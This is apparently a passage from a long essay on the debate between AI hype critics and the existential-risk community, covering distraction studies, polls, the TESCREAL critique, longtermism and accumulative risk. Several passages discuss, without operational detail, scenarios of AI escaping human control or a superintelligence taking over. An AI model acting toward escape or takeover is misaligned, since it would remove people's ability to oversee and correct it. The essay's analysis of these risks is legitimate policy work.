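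A company can profit from a warning that independent people also believe. A manufacturer of flood barriers gains when people fear floods, but its profits don't affect whether the river rises. Its interest should mainly make people more cautious about its advice on what to buy. Likewise, the remedies AI companies propose deserve more suspicion than their warnings. The views of Hinton, Bengio and half the researchers in a survey can support the claim that AI might be catastrophic, but not the claim that Anthropic should help to choose its own inspectors.

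### Who is being accused

Much of the bad feeling between the two groups arises because critics don't say whom they are accusing. Someone who fears extinction can fully agree that "the industry is using doom to sell its products", since that charge is against companies. But "talk of extinction is marketing" also accuses people who have never sold anything of being either liars or fools. This broader charge has also attracted unexpected supporters. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups who oppose regulation were helping to spread the idea that AI safety is a "psyop" run for the large technology companies.

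Some hype critics use the extinction warnings to argue against AI companies without accepting that the warnings are true. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction. It argues that if the executives are telling the truth, they should not build the technology, and if they are exaggerating, they are deceiving the public about a product that can cause other catastrophes. In either case, the magazine sees no reason to leave the decision to private companies. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would fully agree that the executives should not build the technology if their warnings are true.

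The news site Zeteo published an essay by Soares, as the opposing view, the day before it ran Marx's. The two disagree about whether superintelligence is coming. According to the headline of Marx's essay, the companies want people to believe in doom so that they can make money. But Soares wants nobody to build superintelligence, which would leave Anthropic and OpenAI with none to sell.

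## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Even a sincere warning of extinction that makes nobody any money can do damage if it takes attention that other problems need. Many hype critics think this is happening. Their claim is causal, so people can test at least part of it without first agreeing whether AI could kill everyone.

### Nature, Noema and Jacobin

More than 100 AI professors and the heads of several AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, released in May 2023. In June, the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and thought it suited technology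 companies, which repeats the accusation about motives.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explained how the distraction would happen, which most people who made the claim that summer did not. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects. Richards and colleagues feared that extinction would take attention and resources from mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse, biased decision-making systems, cyberattacks and lost jobs. They also thought the two kinds of danger could call for conflicting rules. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense if the aim is to stop an AI escaping human control, but it could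 make the technology less transparent and help a few companies to monopolise it.

Three of the four writers are university researchers in Montreal, and the fourth is a vice president at Google. They call today's models very impressive and do not want research on extinction to stop. They object only to ranking AI's extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war. So someone can believe that talk of extinction distracts from present harms without being much of a critic of AI hype.

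Branko Marcetic revived the claim in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), about two weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. His version was milder than Richard Seymour's, which Jacobin had published eight days earlier and which dismissed extinction as a fantasy. Marcetic did not think people were wrong to worry about superintelligence, but he considered the debate largely beside the point because AI is already doing immense harm through its mistakes. In his first example, which came from CNN, an American military analyst used a chatbot in spring 2026 to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and officials discovered the error only after military aircraft had taken off for an operation to board the ship.

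Marcetic also blames AI targeting for much of the destruction in Gaza, and for part of the chain of errors that led American forces to kill scores of Iranian schoolgirls. In the Iranian case, he writes, staff had cut the time spent choosing targets from hours to a few minutes and assumed the software would catch any mistakes. His other main example is university students, 95% of whom now use AI for their assignments. He says they are graduating with worse memories and less ability to think critically.

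The existential-risk community accepts most of these harms as real. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged several of them when it defended the pause letter. In August 2023, the AI safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay for Time, that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues expected everyone to agree that AI should stay out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, and the *AI 2027* team has since taken that position jointly with Narayanan and Kapoor. The disagreement is about which harms should take priority. Even there, Marcetic's example of the ship is hard to classify as only a present harm, since he mentions it partly because a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten the species.

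### Four kinds of attention

"Attention" here can mean at least four things, namely public concern, news coverage, research money and lawmakers' time. Any one of them could run short while the others don't, and each needs its own evidence. Researchers could test the effect on public concern by checking whether people worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction. They could test the effect on news coverage by counting stories about present harms before and after a surge in coverage of extinction. Evidence about money would have to come from grants, and evidence about lawmakers' time from bills, hearings and summits.

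In all four cases, talk of extinction might displace something unrelated to AI. An editor who runs an extra story about extinction may drop one about football. Interest in one danger of a technology can also make people more curious about its other dangers, and then present harms would get more attention.

### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have run the most direct test of public concern. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

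The design was the same each time. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with its opening text. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on AI's capability to cause each outcome, the likelihood of the outcome within ten years, and the impact if it happened.

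The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. A P value is the probability of a result at least this large occurring by chance if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted figure accounts for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, since testing that many will produce some striking results by chance.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
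| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
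| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, without making them think it was less capable of immediate harm. In Study 1, they made people think it was more capable of both. All but one of the estimated effects on how capable people thought AI was of immediate harm are positive, though most are too weak to distinguish from zero.

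The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The distraction claim predicts this fall, and its adjusted P of 0.051 is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to ignore. But Study 3, which was larger, did not replicate it. Its figures imply a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so the change in method may have mattered. In Study 2, half the participants were British and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while in Study 3 everyone was American and rated all the statements.

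It is also odd that participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, though they thought existential risks less likely. It is hard to believe that most people think a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than biased software, so participants may not have understood the question as the researchers intended.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would test only the first of the four claims. The participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, while the public has been hearing about extinction for years. More importantly, someone can rate both dangers ten out of ten, but an editor has to choose which story leads the front page, and a foundation has to divide a limited budget. So even if individual people can worry about both dangers at once, institutions may not act on both.

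Narayanan responded to the paper by publicly admitting that he had been wrong to think talk of extinction would distract from present harms, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished its effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from its effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thought that the feared distraction had not happened in either case.

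### Polls after the September alarm

Warnings of extinction dominated news about AI for weeks in September 2026, which provided a much larger, though uncontrolled, test. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. If fear of extinction drove out everyday worries, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives should have fallen, but it was 53%, little changed since March.

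Asking whether a harm comes from people using AI doesn't cleanly separate present harms from future ones. Many in the existential-risk community worry that a terrorist could build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, which would be a future harm caused by a person using AI.

Other polls had similar results. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Much of the hype critics' natural audience has therefore become more afraid of extinction. That audience does not seem to have become complacent about AI in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats said the risks are very serious, compared with 29%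 of Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were concerned about losing jobs to AI and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. The Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that worries about AI's effects on the environment and education also grew, mainly among young adults.

Polls like these can't show what would have happened without the extinction headlines. Worry about education might have grown even faster. But a strong distraction effect should have been visible in a year like 2026, and these figures show no sign of one.

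### Which warnings move people

Some campaigners who fear extinction have concluded that they should talk about it less. The Seismic Foundation wants the public to demand action on AI risk, including the risk of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the foundation and its partners asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four random messages. This forced people to choose between messages, which the rating scales in the Zurich experiments did not.

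Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did very well. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in search data. Despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and an international summit, few people ever searched for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

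The test measured what people said would move them, not what they did. Its focus groups also complicate the result for jobs, because people cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but many thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the danger with politics. The fieldwork was in October 2025, eleven months before Coxon's resignation, and existential risk might score better now. Still, existential risk was the least persuasive of the six themes, so it seems unlikely to have been distracting the public from the others.

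This may not fully reassure hype critics. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children partly because this could lead to laws to prevent catastrophe. A parent who joins such a campaign because of concerns about chatbots and suicide might reasonably ask whether its organisers would continue it after winning rules on superintelligence.

### News, money and lawmakers

There is less evidence on the other three claims. On the complaint about news coverage, the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports on a paper in which academic ethicists accuse technology leaders of monopolising the discussion and blame reporters for inviting them to predict disaster. Television coverage in September 2026 lends the complaint some support.

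But people who feel that extinction is crowding out present harms can be right about the share of coverage and still be wrong about the amount. Suppose newspapers run 10 stories on extinction and 90 on present harms in one month, then 60 and 110 in the next. The share on present harms falls from 90% to about 65%, even though newspapers ran 20 more stories about them. CNN published one of Marcetic's own examples, the story of the Chinese ship, on 18 September, during the alarm. In Merchant's experience, the alarm also brought in new people. He rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but people who seldom talk about AI were asking him that month how worried they should be, and he thought the idea might help fuel the movement against large technology companies.

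Google searches from 2023 give a rough picture of what happened after the first big wave of extinction coverage. Search interest in "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and copyright was higher after that spring than in the months before it, while interest in autonomous weapons was lower. These changes partly reflect growing interest in AI generally. Once that growth is accounted for, when people searched more about existential risk, they searched somewhat less about copyright and somewhat more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Emily Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, all critics of the industry, gained Twitter followers quickly during or soon after the same period.

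Organisations that work on present harms did not obviously suffer financially in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its grants to Timnit Gebru's research institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without giving a timetable.

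These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not a slow shift. Foundations take months to decide, and the Ford Foundation was never likely to switch to funding work on superintelligence. Grants from 2023 also don't show how the money is divided in 2026. A better test would compare total funding for both fields year by year, including what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. It would also have to estimate where the money for extinction research would otherwise have gone. Donors from the effective altruism movement would probably have spent much of it on malaria or animal welfare rather than algorithmic bias.

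The best evidence that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms is the AI Safety Summit the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is sensible only if those bodies do handle them.

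American policy that autumn counts against the claim. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangers from the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts legislative attention, but she called the order quite comprehensive. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. Referring to the order, Narayanan said that the safety and ethics coalitions had benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

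Policymakers turned away from extinction risk at the Paris summit in 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The essay welcomes this for now, because more urgent risks should get most of the effort. If attention to extinction had been holding back work on those risks, that work should have gained when the attention faded, but such a gain is hard to see in the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues cite America's AI Action Plan as an example of what happens when the public isn't pressing for action: policy that favours the industry and faster development over reducing risk, which neither the critics of hype nor the existential-risk community wanted.

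### How unlikely is unlikely enough to ignore?

Price's reply to Nature, which doesn't depend on who gets the grants, is that the editors overlooked a basic rule of risk management. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He calls this "big bang, low bar". An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing one heart attack is so dangerous. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse. In each case, the side whose mistake would do more harm has to prove more. Price concludes that people who want to set extinction aside have more to prove, even if they are experts.

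His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. For AI, where eight billion lives are at stake, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

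The comparison with aviation is very crude, as he admits, because a rate per flight differs from the risk of a whole technology. But the arithmetic supports his point, since a 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, and a 1% chance amounts to 80 million.

Richards and colleagues had compared this sort of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Even the tiniest chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else, which makes sensible discussion of priorities impossible. This is a good objection to arguments that count an unlimited number of future people, which belong to a dispute about values. It doesn't work against Price, who relies only on the deaths of everyone alive, a finite loss. He also accepts that a rule letting any tiny probability block any project would be useless,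 but he answers that the probabilities people give for AI are very far from tiny.

That answer relies on experts whom others reject. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. They argue that such an AI would still need people to mine its metals and build its power plants, and that fully automating the economy would take long enough for humans to notice and intervene. They may be right. But a reader who is 90% sure they are, and who thinks there is a 10% chance that the right figure for extinction is 10%, should still put the danger at 1% or more. A figure below one in a million would require near certainty that the worried experts are wrong, and arguments about supply chains don't justify that much certainty.

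Both the Noema essay and *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the fast.ai website, offer another reason for doubt. If researchers truly believed that AI might kill everyone, they would stop building it or call for its elimination, and most had done neither. This challenge was fair in 2023 but is somewhat weaker now, because Yudkowsky and Soares do want to stop the work, Coxon gave up his job, and fear of rivals can explain why other believers continue.

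Price's rule covers when people must not ignore a danger, but not how much they should spend on it. That depends on what the next dollar or hour would achieve. A large danger that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a small one with a known remedy. Richards and colleagues make this point when they object that guessing how a superintelligence might manipulate people produces no concrete measures, while training people to recognise AI scams does.

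Their comparison with asteroids fits both this view and Price's. They point out that governments spend relatively little on preventing an impact because one is so unlikely. But governments do pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into one to change its orbit. Few people accuse those astronomers of distracting the public from climate change, because the effort is small and roughly matches a probability that scientists can estimate. There is no agreed probability for extinction from AI, so someone who puts it at 10% will think a lawmaker's hour on the subject worthwhile, while someone who puts it at zero will think the hour wasted, even if it takes nothing away from anyone else.

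## The dispute over values and power

Hype critics and the existential-risk community would still have part of their dispute even if they agreed about what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how likely it is to escape control. When Gebru, Bender and their co-authors attacked longtermism in their reply to the pause letter, they were objecting to a view about whose interests come first, which no benchmark result can settle. Other critics object to the power that the word "safety" gives to the companies and experts who define it.

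### The TESCREAL paper

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why so many companies want to build AGI. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, gives their answer on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*: the thinking behind the goal has its roots in "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They link the two through seven ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper, describes them roughly as follows.

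| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman" |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, growth and lifespan should expand without limit (an early, libertarian form of transhumanism) |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a break in history, after which change is too fast to understand |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines, spread beyond Earth and remake the universe |
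| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; the community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a leading moral priority |

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists Gebru and Torres's reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle. The ideologies share ancestors and members, and include predictions of both paradise and apocalypse. Gebru and Torres also find discriminatory attitudes throughout the movement and trace much of its influence to the same few billionaires.

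Gebru and Torres allege that TESCREAL belongs to a second wave of eugenics. In the first wave, Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging people they thought fit to have children and preventing others from doing so. California sterilised people by force from 1909 to 1979. In the 1990s new genetic technology made it conceivable to change human beings within a single generation, and a second wave of enthusiasts presented this as personal choice. Gebru and Torres's clearest link between the two waves is Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism in a 1957 essay and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

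Torres had already given more recent evidence in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig. Nick Bostrom listed the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children than intelligent people as an existential risk. He also once sent a racist email to the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom apologised after Torres found the email, but Torres thinks he did not apologise for its claim about race and intelligence.

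The paper's most important claim for hype critics is that hope for AGI and fear of it are "two sides of the same coin". People who hold both believe that an AGI that did what its makers wanted could end disease and death and help our descendants settle the galaxy, but that one that didn't could kill everyone and destroy that future. This gives them the motive Seymour described, to build AGI before somebody careless does. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres calls these ideas the root cause of the AGI race.

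The funding history supports much of this. According to Globaia, Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute Yudkowsky founded and was an early investor in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute behind the pause letter, also invested early in DeepMind. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, most of it from people linked to these movements, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Some of the people who worried earliest about AGI therefore helped fund the companies now building it, which ought to embarrass the existential-risk community.

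It is harder to show that the ideas still drive the race to build AGI. Torres grants in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google want profits. Shareholders can also back a data centre for the return without having any opinion about posthumans. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views.

### Ancestry and belief

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, concedes that the label helps outsiders. Despite their differences, Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, who for a while put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree that citizens should choose their leaders by voting.

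Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats everyone who holds one of these ideas as holding all seven. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. The comparison with political parties also shows that people who share a worldview can still be real opponents, as Republicans and Democrats are, and as Yudkowsky and Andreessen are.

The argument from eugenics also risks the genetic fallacy, because an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical ideas of correlation and regression. Researchers who measure racial bias in software rely on both, and nobody thinks this discredits their findings. Bristow and colleagues report a similar reply from researchers inside and outside AI safety, who say that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the first people to worry about it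 believed.

The history matters for deciding whom to trust. A movement that wants to plan humanity's future should expect questions about which people its founders thought worth including in that future. Racism among its current members would be a serious fault even if all their forecasts came true.

### When longtermism changes the answer

Longtermism comes in stronger and weaker forms. *Eigenism* (2026) quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who wrote in 2019 that when we evaluate actions, short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers" because so many people might live later. Bostrom has estimated that the universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. Critics object that this reasoning would require us to sacrifice people alive today for a tiny reduction in the risk to people who may never exist.

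An example shows when the objection applies. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first will certainly save a million people from malaria, and the second lowers the probability of human extinction by *d*. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, the second programme saves 8 billion × *d* lives on average, so it is better if *d* is more than 1 in 8,000. If we also count Bostrom's future people, it is better if *d* is more than about 1 in 10<sup>52</sup>. A programme that cuts the risk by 1 in 1,000 saves 8 million living people on average, so it is better by either count. One that cuts the risk by 1 in a million saves 8,000, and only a longtermist would prefer it to the malaria programme.

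Longtermism therefore makes a difference only when the reduction in risk is small. Brennan says that people who worry about AI hardly ever rely on such small reductions, because they expect powerful AI well before 2100 and consider the danger substantial. Extinction in thirty years would kill most people now in school, and people can want to prevent that without caring about the far future. Egalitarians have the same reason to prevent it, since the world's poorest people would die with everyone else. This is why Häggström advised safety advocates to stop appealing to future generations in public.

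Brennan goes too far in concluding that the real disagreement is about facts and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". According to Truthdig, when someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". People who count only the living might also accept terrible losses to prevent extinction, but they wouldn't give reaching the stars as their reason, and they would care enormously whether ten thousand or seven billion people survived. Brennan also defends Yudkowsky's support for a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that develop dangerous AI, pointing out that nuclear powers have weighed such risks since 1945. That is a reasonable defence of the treaty, but the remark about survivors is still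 longtermist.

Critics sometimes call arguments longtermist when they aren't. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Andreessen's duty to develop AI as a "longtermist obligation". However, he hopes AI will prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics, and people don't need to be longtermists to want that.

Torres and Yudkowsky disagree deeply about what the future is for, but both would forbid AI companies to build AGI. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and asks how anyone could enforce it without the threat of force.

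### What the word "safety" leaves out

Some critics would keep their distance from AI safety even if every safety researcher gave up longtermism. On 1 November 2023, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said that AI safety had to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Many people who worry about present harms applauded. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Chen (2023) warned them that the word “safety” could limit what they could ask for.

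Chen bases his warning on American history as told by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s and early 1950s the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and promised them a right to safety from "lawless violence", which implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers came to argue about whether the police followed proper procedures, and the government modernised police forces. Chen says these reforms helped to fill American prisons. He fears that campaigners who want to challenge mass data collection and workers' lack of power will similarly be able to ask only for audits, evaluations and reporting requirements.

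A warehouse owner might use AI to time every movement the workers make. An auditor can check whether the cameras recognise dark-skinned workers as reliably as light-skinned ones, whether the data are secure and whether the timings are accurate. Even if the system passes every check, the workers still have no say in whether their employer watches them all day or who gets the money their extra speed earns.

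Companies' own safety rules bring the problem closer to the existential-risk community. The leading developers publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities that would make them add safeguards or stop. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer chooses the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own precautions are sufficient. The company thereby decides which risks are tolerable, a decision that belongs to society.

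Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that the risks companies choose to cover in their frameworks are mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under most of the frameworks, a model that systematically disadvantaged Black people seeking homes or jobs would not trigger any safeguard. The exceptions are those of NVIDIA and Cohere, which cover discrimination. Silva and Oduro think this follows from an old habit of treating the well-being of a white elite as the well-being of humanity, so that harm to Black people is classed as bias instead of catastrophe, the term used for harm to everyone.

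Silva and Oduro also had language models classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, published from 2020 to 2025. Safety's share of the papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking that of ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. These contrasts are partly a product of the method. Each paper could belong to only one field, and the definition of ethics included research on discrimination, so a paper about a racist chatbot would normally count as ethics whoever wrote it. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions were their main design decision. The finding that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics is less affected by this problem, and it fits Chen's description of a field that prefers technical checks.

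Chen's history shows that talk of safety can narrow politics, but not that it has done so with AI. His objection also applies to much of AI ethics, where researchers have spent years auditing software for bias. Silva and Oduro admit that such work has often been ineffective because researchers misunderstood the society around the software. The objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, because their proposed ban on superintelligence is as political as any demand in Chen's essay.

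### The argument from power

Some people who want the two groups to cooperate argue that they already have the same enemy. The argument goes like this:

1. A few companies decide what AI to build and when to release it, and hardly anyone outside can overrule them.
2. They can therefore keep the profits from their products while workers, artists and people whom software misjudges bear the costs.
3. The same freedom would let them build something catastrophic, since each company wants to stay ahead and nobody has the authority to stop them.
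4. Whatever one believes about AI's abilities, the remedy is to take these decisions away from the companies.

An advantage of this argument is that people can accept it without changing their minds about language models. Like the Current Affairs argument about executives' warnings, it leads to the same conclusion whether the danger is real or exaggerated.

Gebru and Torres make another argument that both groups could use. Engineers test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list all its uses. Globaia gives the example of Galactica, a model that Meta said could summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should instead build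 systems with a defined purpose, and many people who fear extinction would welcome that.

The hard case for the argument is someone who fears an AI that acts against every human, including its owners. In that scenario the owners die too, or lose control like everyone else. Unaccountable power may explain why the company built the system, but a well-run public laboratory or a workers' cooperative could build the same system, perhaps with voters' approval, and lose control of it in the same way. This person therefore sees large differences between measures that look alike to someone worried about corporate power.

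| Measure | If the main fear is corporate power | If the main fear is AI that nobody controls |
|---|---|---|
| A legal ban on building superintelligence | Good: it overrules the companies | Good: it is the central demand |
| Outside inspectors who can halt a project | Good | Good, if they can recognise the danger in time |
| Breaking up the largest AI companies | Good | Doubtful: it may put more competitors in the race |
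| Releasing powerful models for anyone to run | Often good: it weakens monopolies | Bad: nobody can recall them |
| One international agency controlling the largest computers | Worrying: it concentrates power again | Good |

The argument from power thus holds for measures that stop or slow the companies, and fails for measures that spread the technology more widely. The alliance still has value, because the demands in the first two rows are large and neither group has won them. But if somebody proposes to solve the problem of power by giving everyone the models, campaigners who joined believing that power was the whole problem will be surprised to find that their allies disagree.

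### How present harms could add up to collapse

Another way to connect the two agendas is to question the idea of existential risk as a single disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller, survivable disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which no single emission does much harm.

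She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040 that she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It unfolds in stages:

1. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it very hard to know what is true. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many people censor themselves.
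2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
3. Attackers have hijacked large networks of household devices, and use them against power grids and communications.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse.
5. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

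No superintelligence appears anywhere in the story. The blackout is the trigger, but the earlier harms are what make it fatal.

Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. If a society's resilience starts at 100, and each year AI-related harms remove 8 points while repairs restore 5, resilience falls to 40 after 20 years. A shock of 40 points, which would have left the society with 60 at the start, now leaves it with nothing. If distrust also slows repairs to 3 points a year, resilience reaches 40 after only 12 years. Reducing disinformation would then help a country survive a blackout, even though it does not protect the power stations.

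Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 spread from one region to the whole world. That shows that a collapse could be worldwide, but not that it would be permanent, and the world recovered from Covid. The scenario is existential only if something prevents the survivors from rebuilding, and that is the weakest step in the argument. She accepts that the hypothesis needs further testing with computer simulations, and that researchers need ways to tell when accumulated damage is approaching a dangerous threshold.

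For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh wants central control similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. She would combine the two, which partly resolves the conflict over central control in the table above. Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that debates about AI safety consider too few of the ways AI could become an existential threat.

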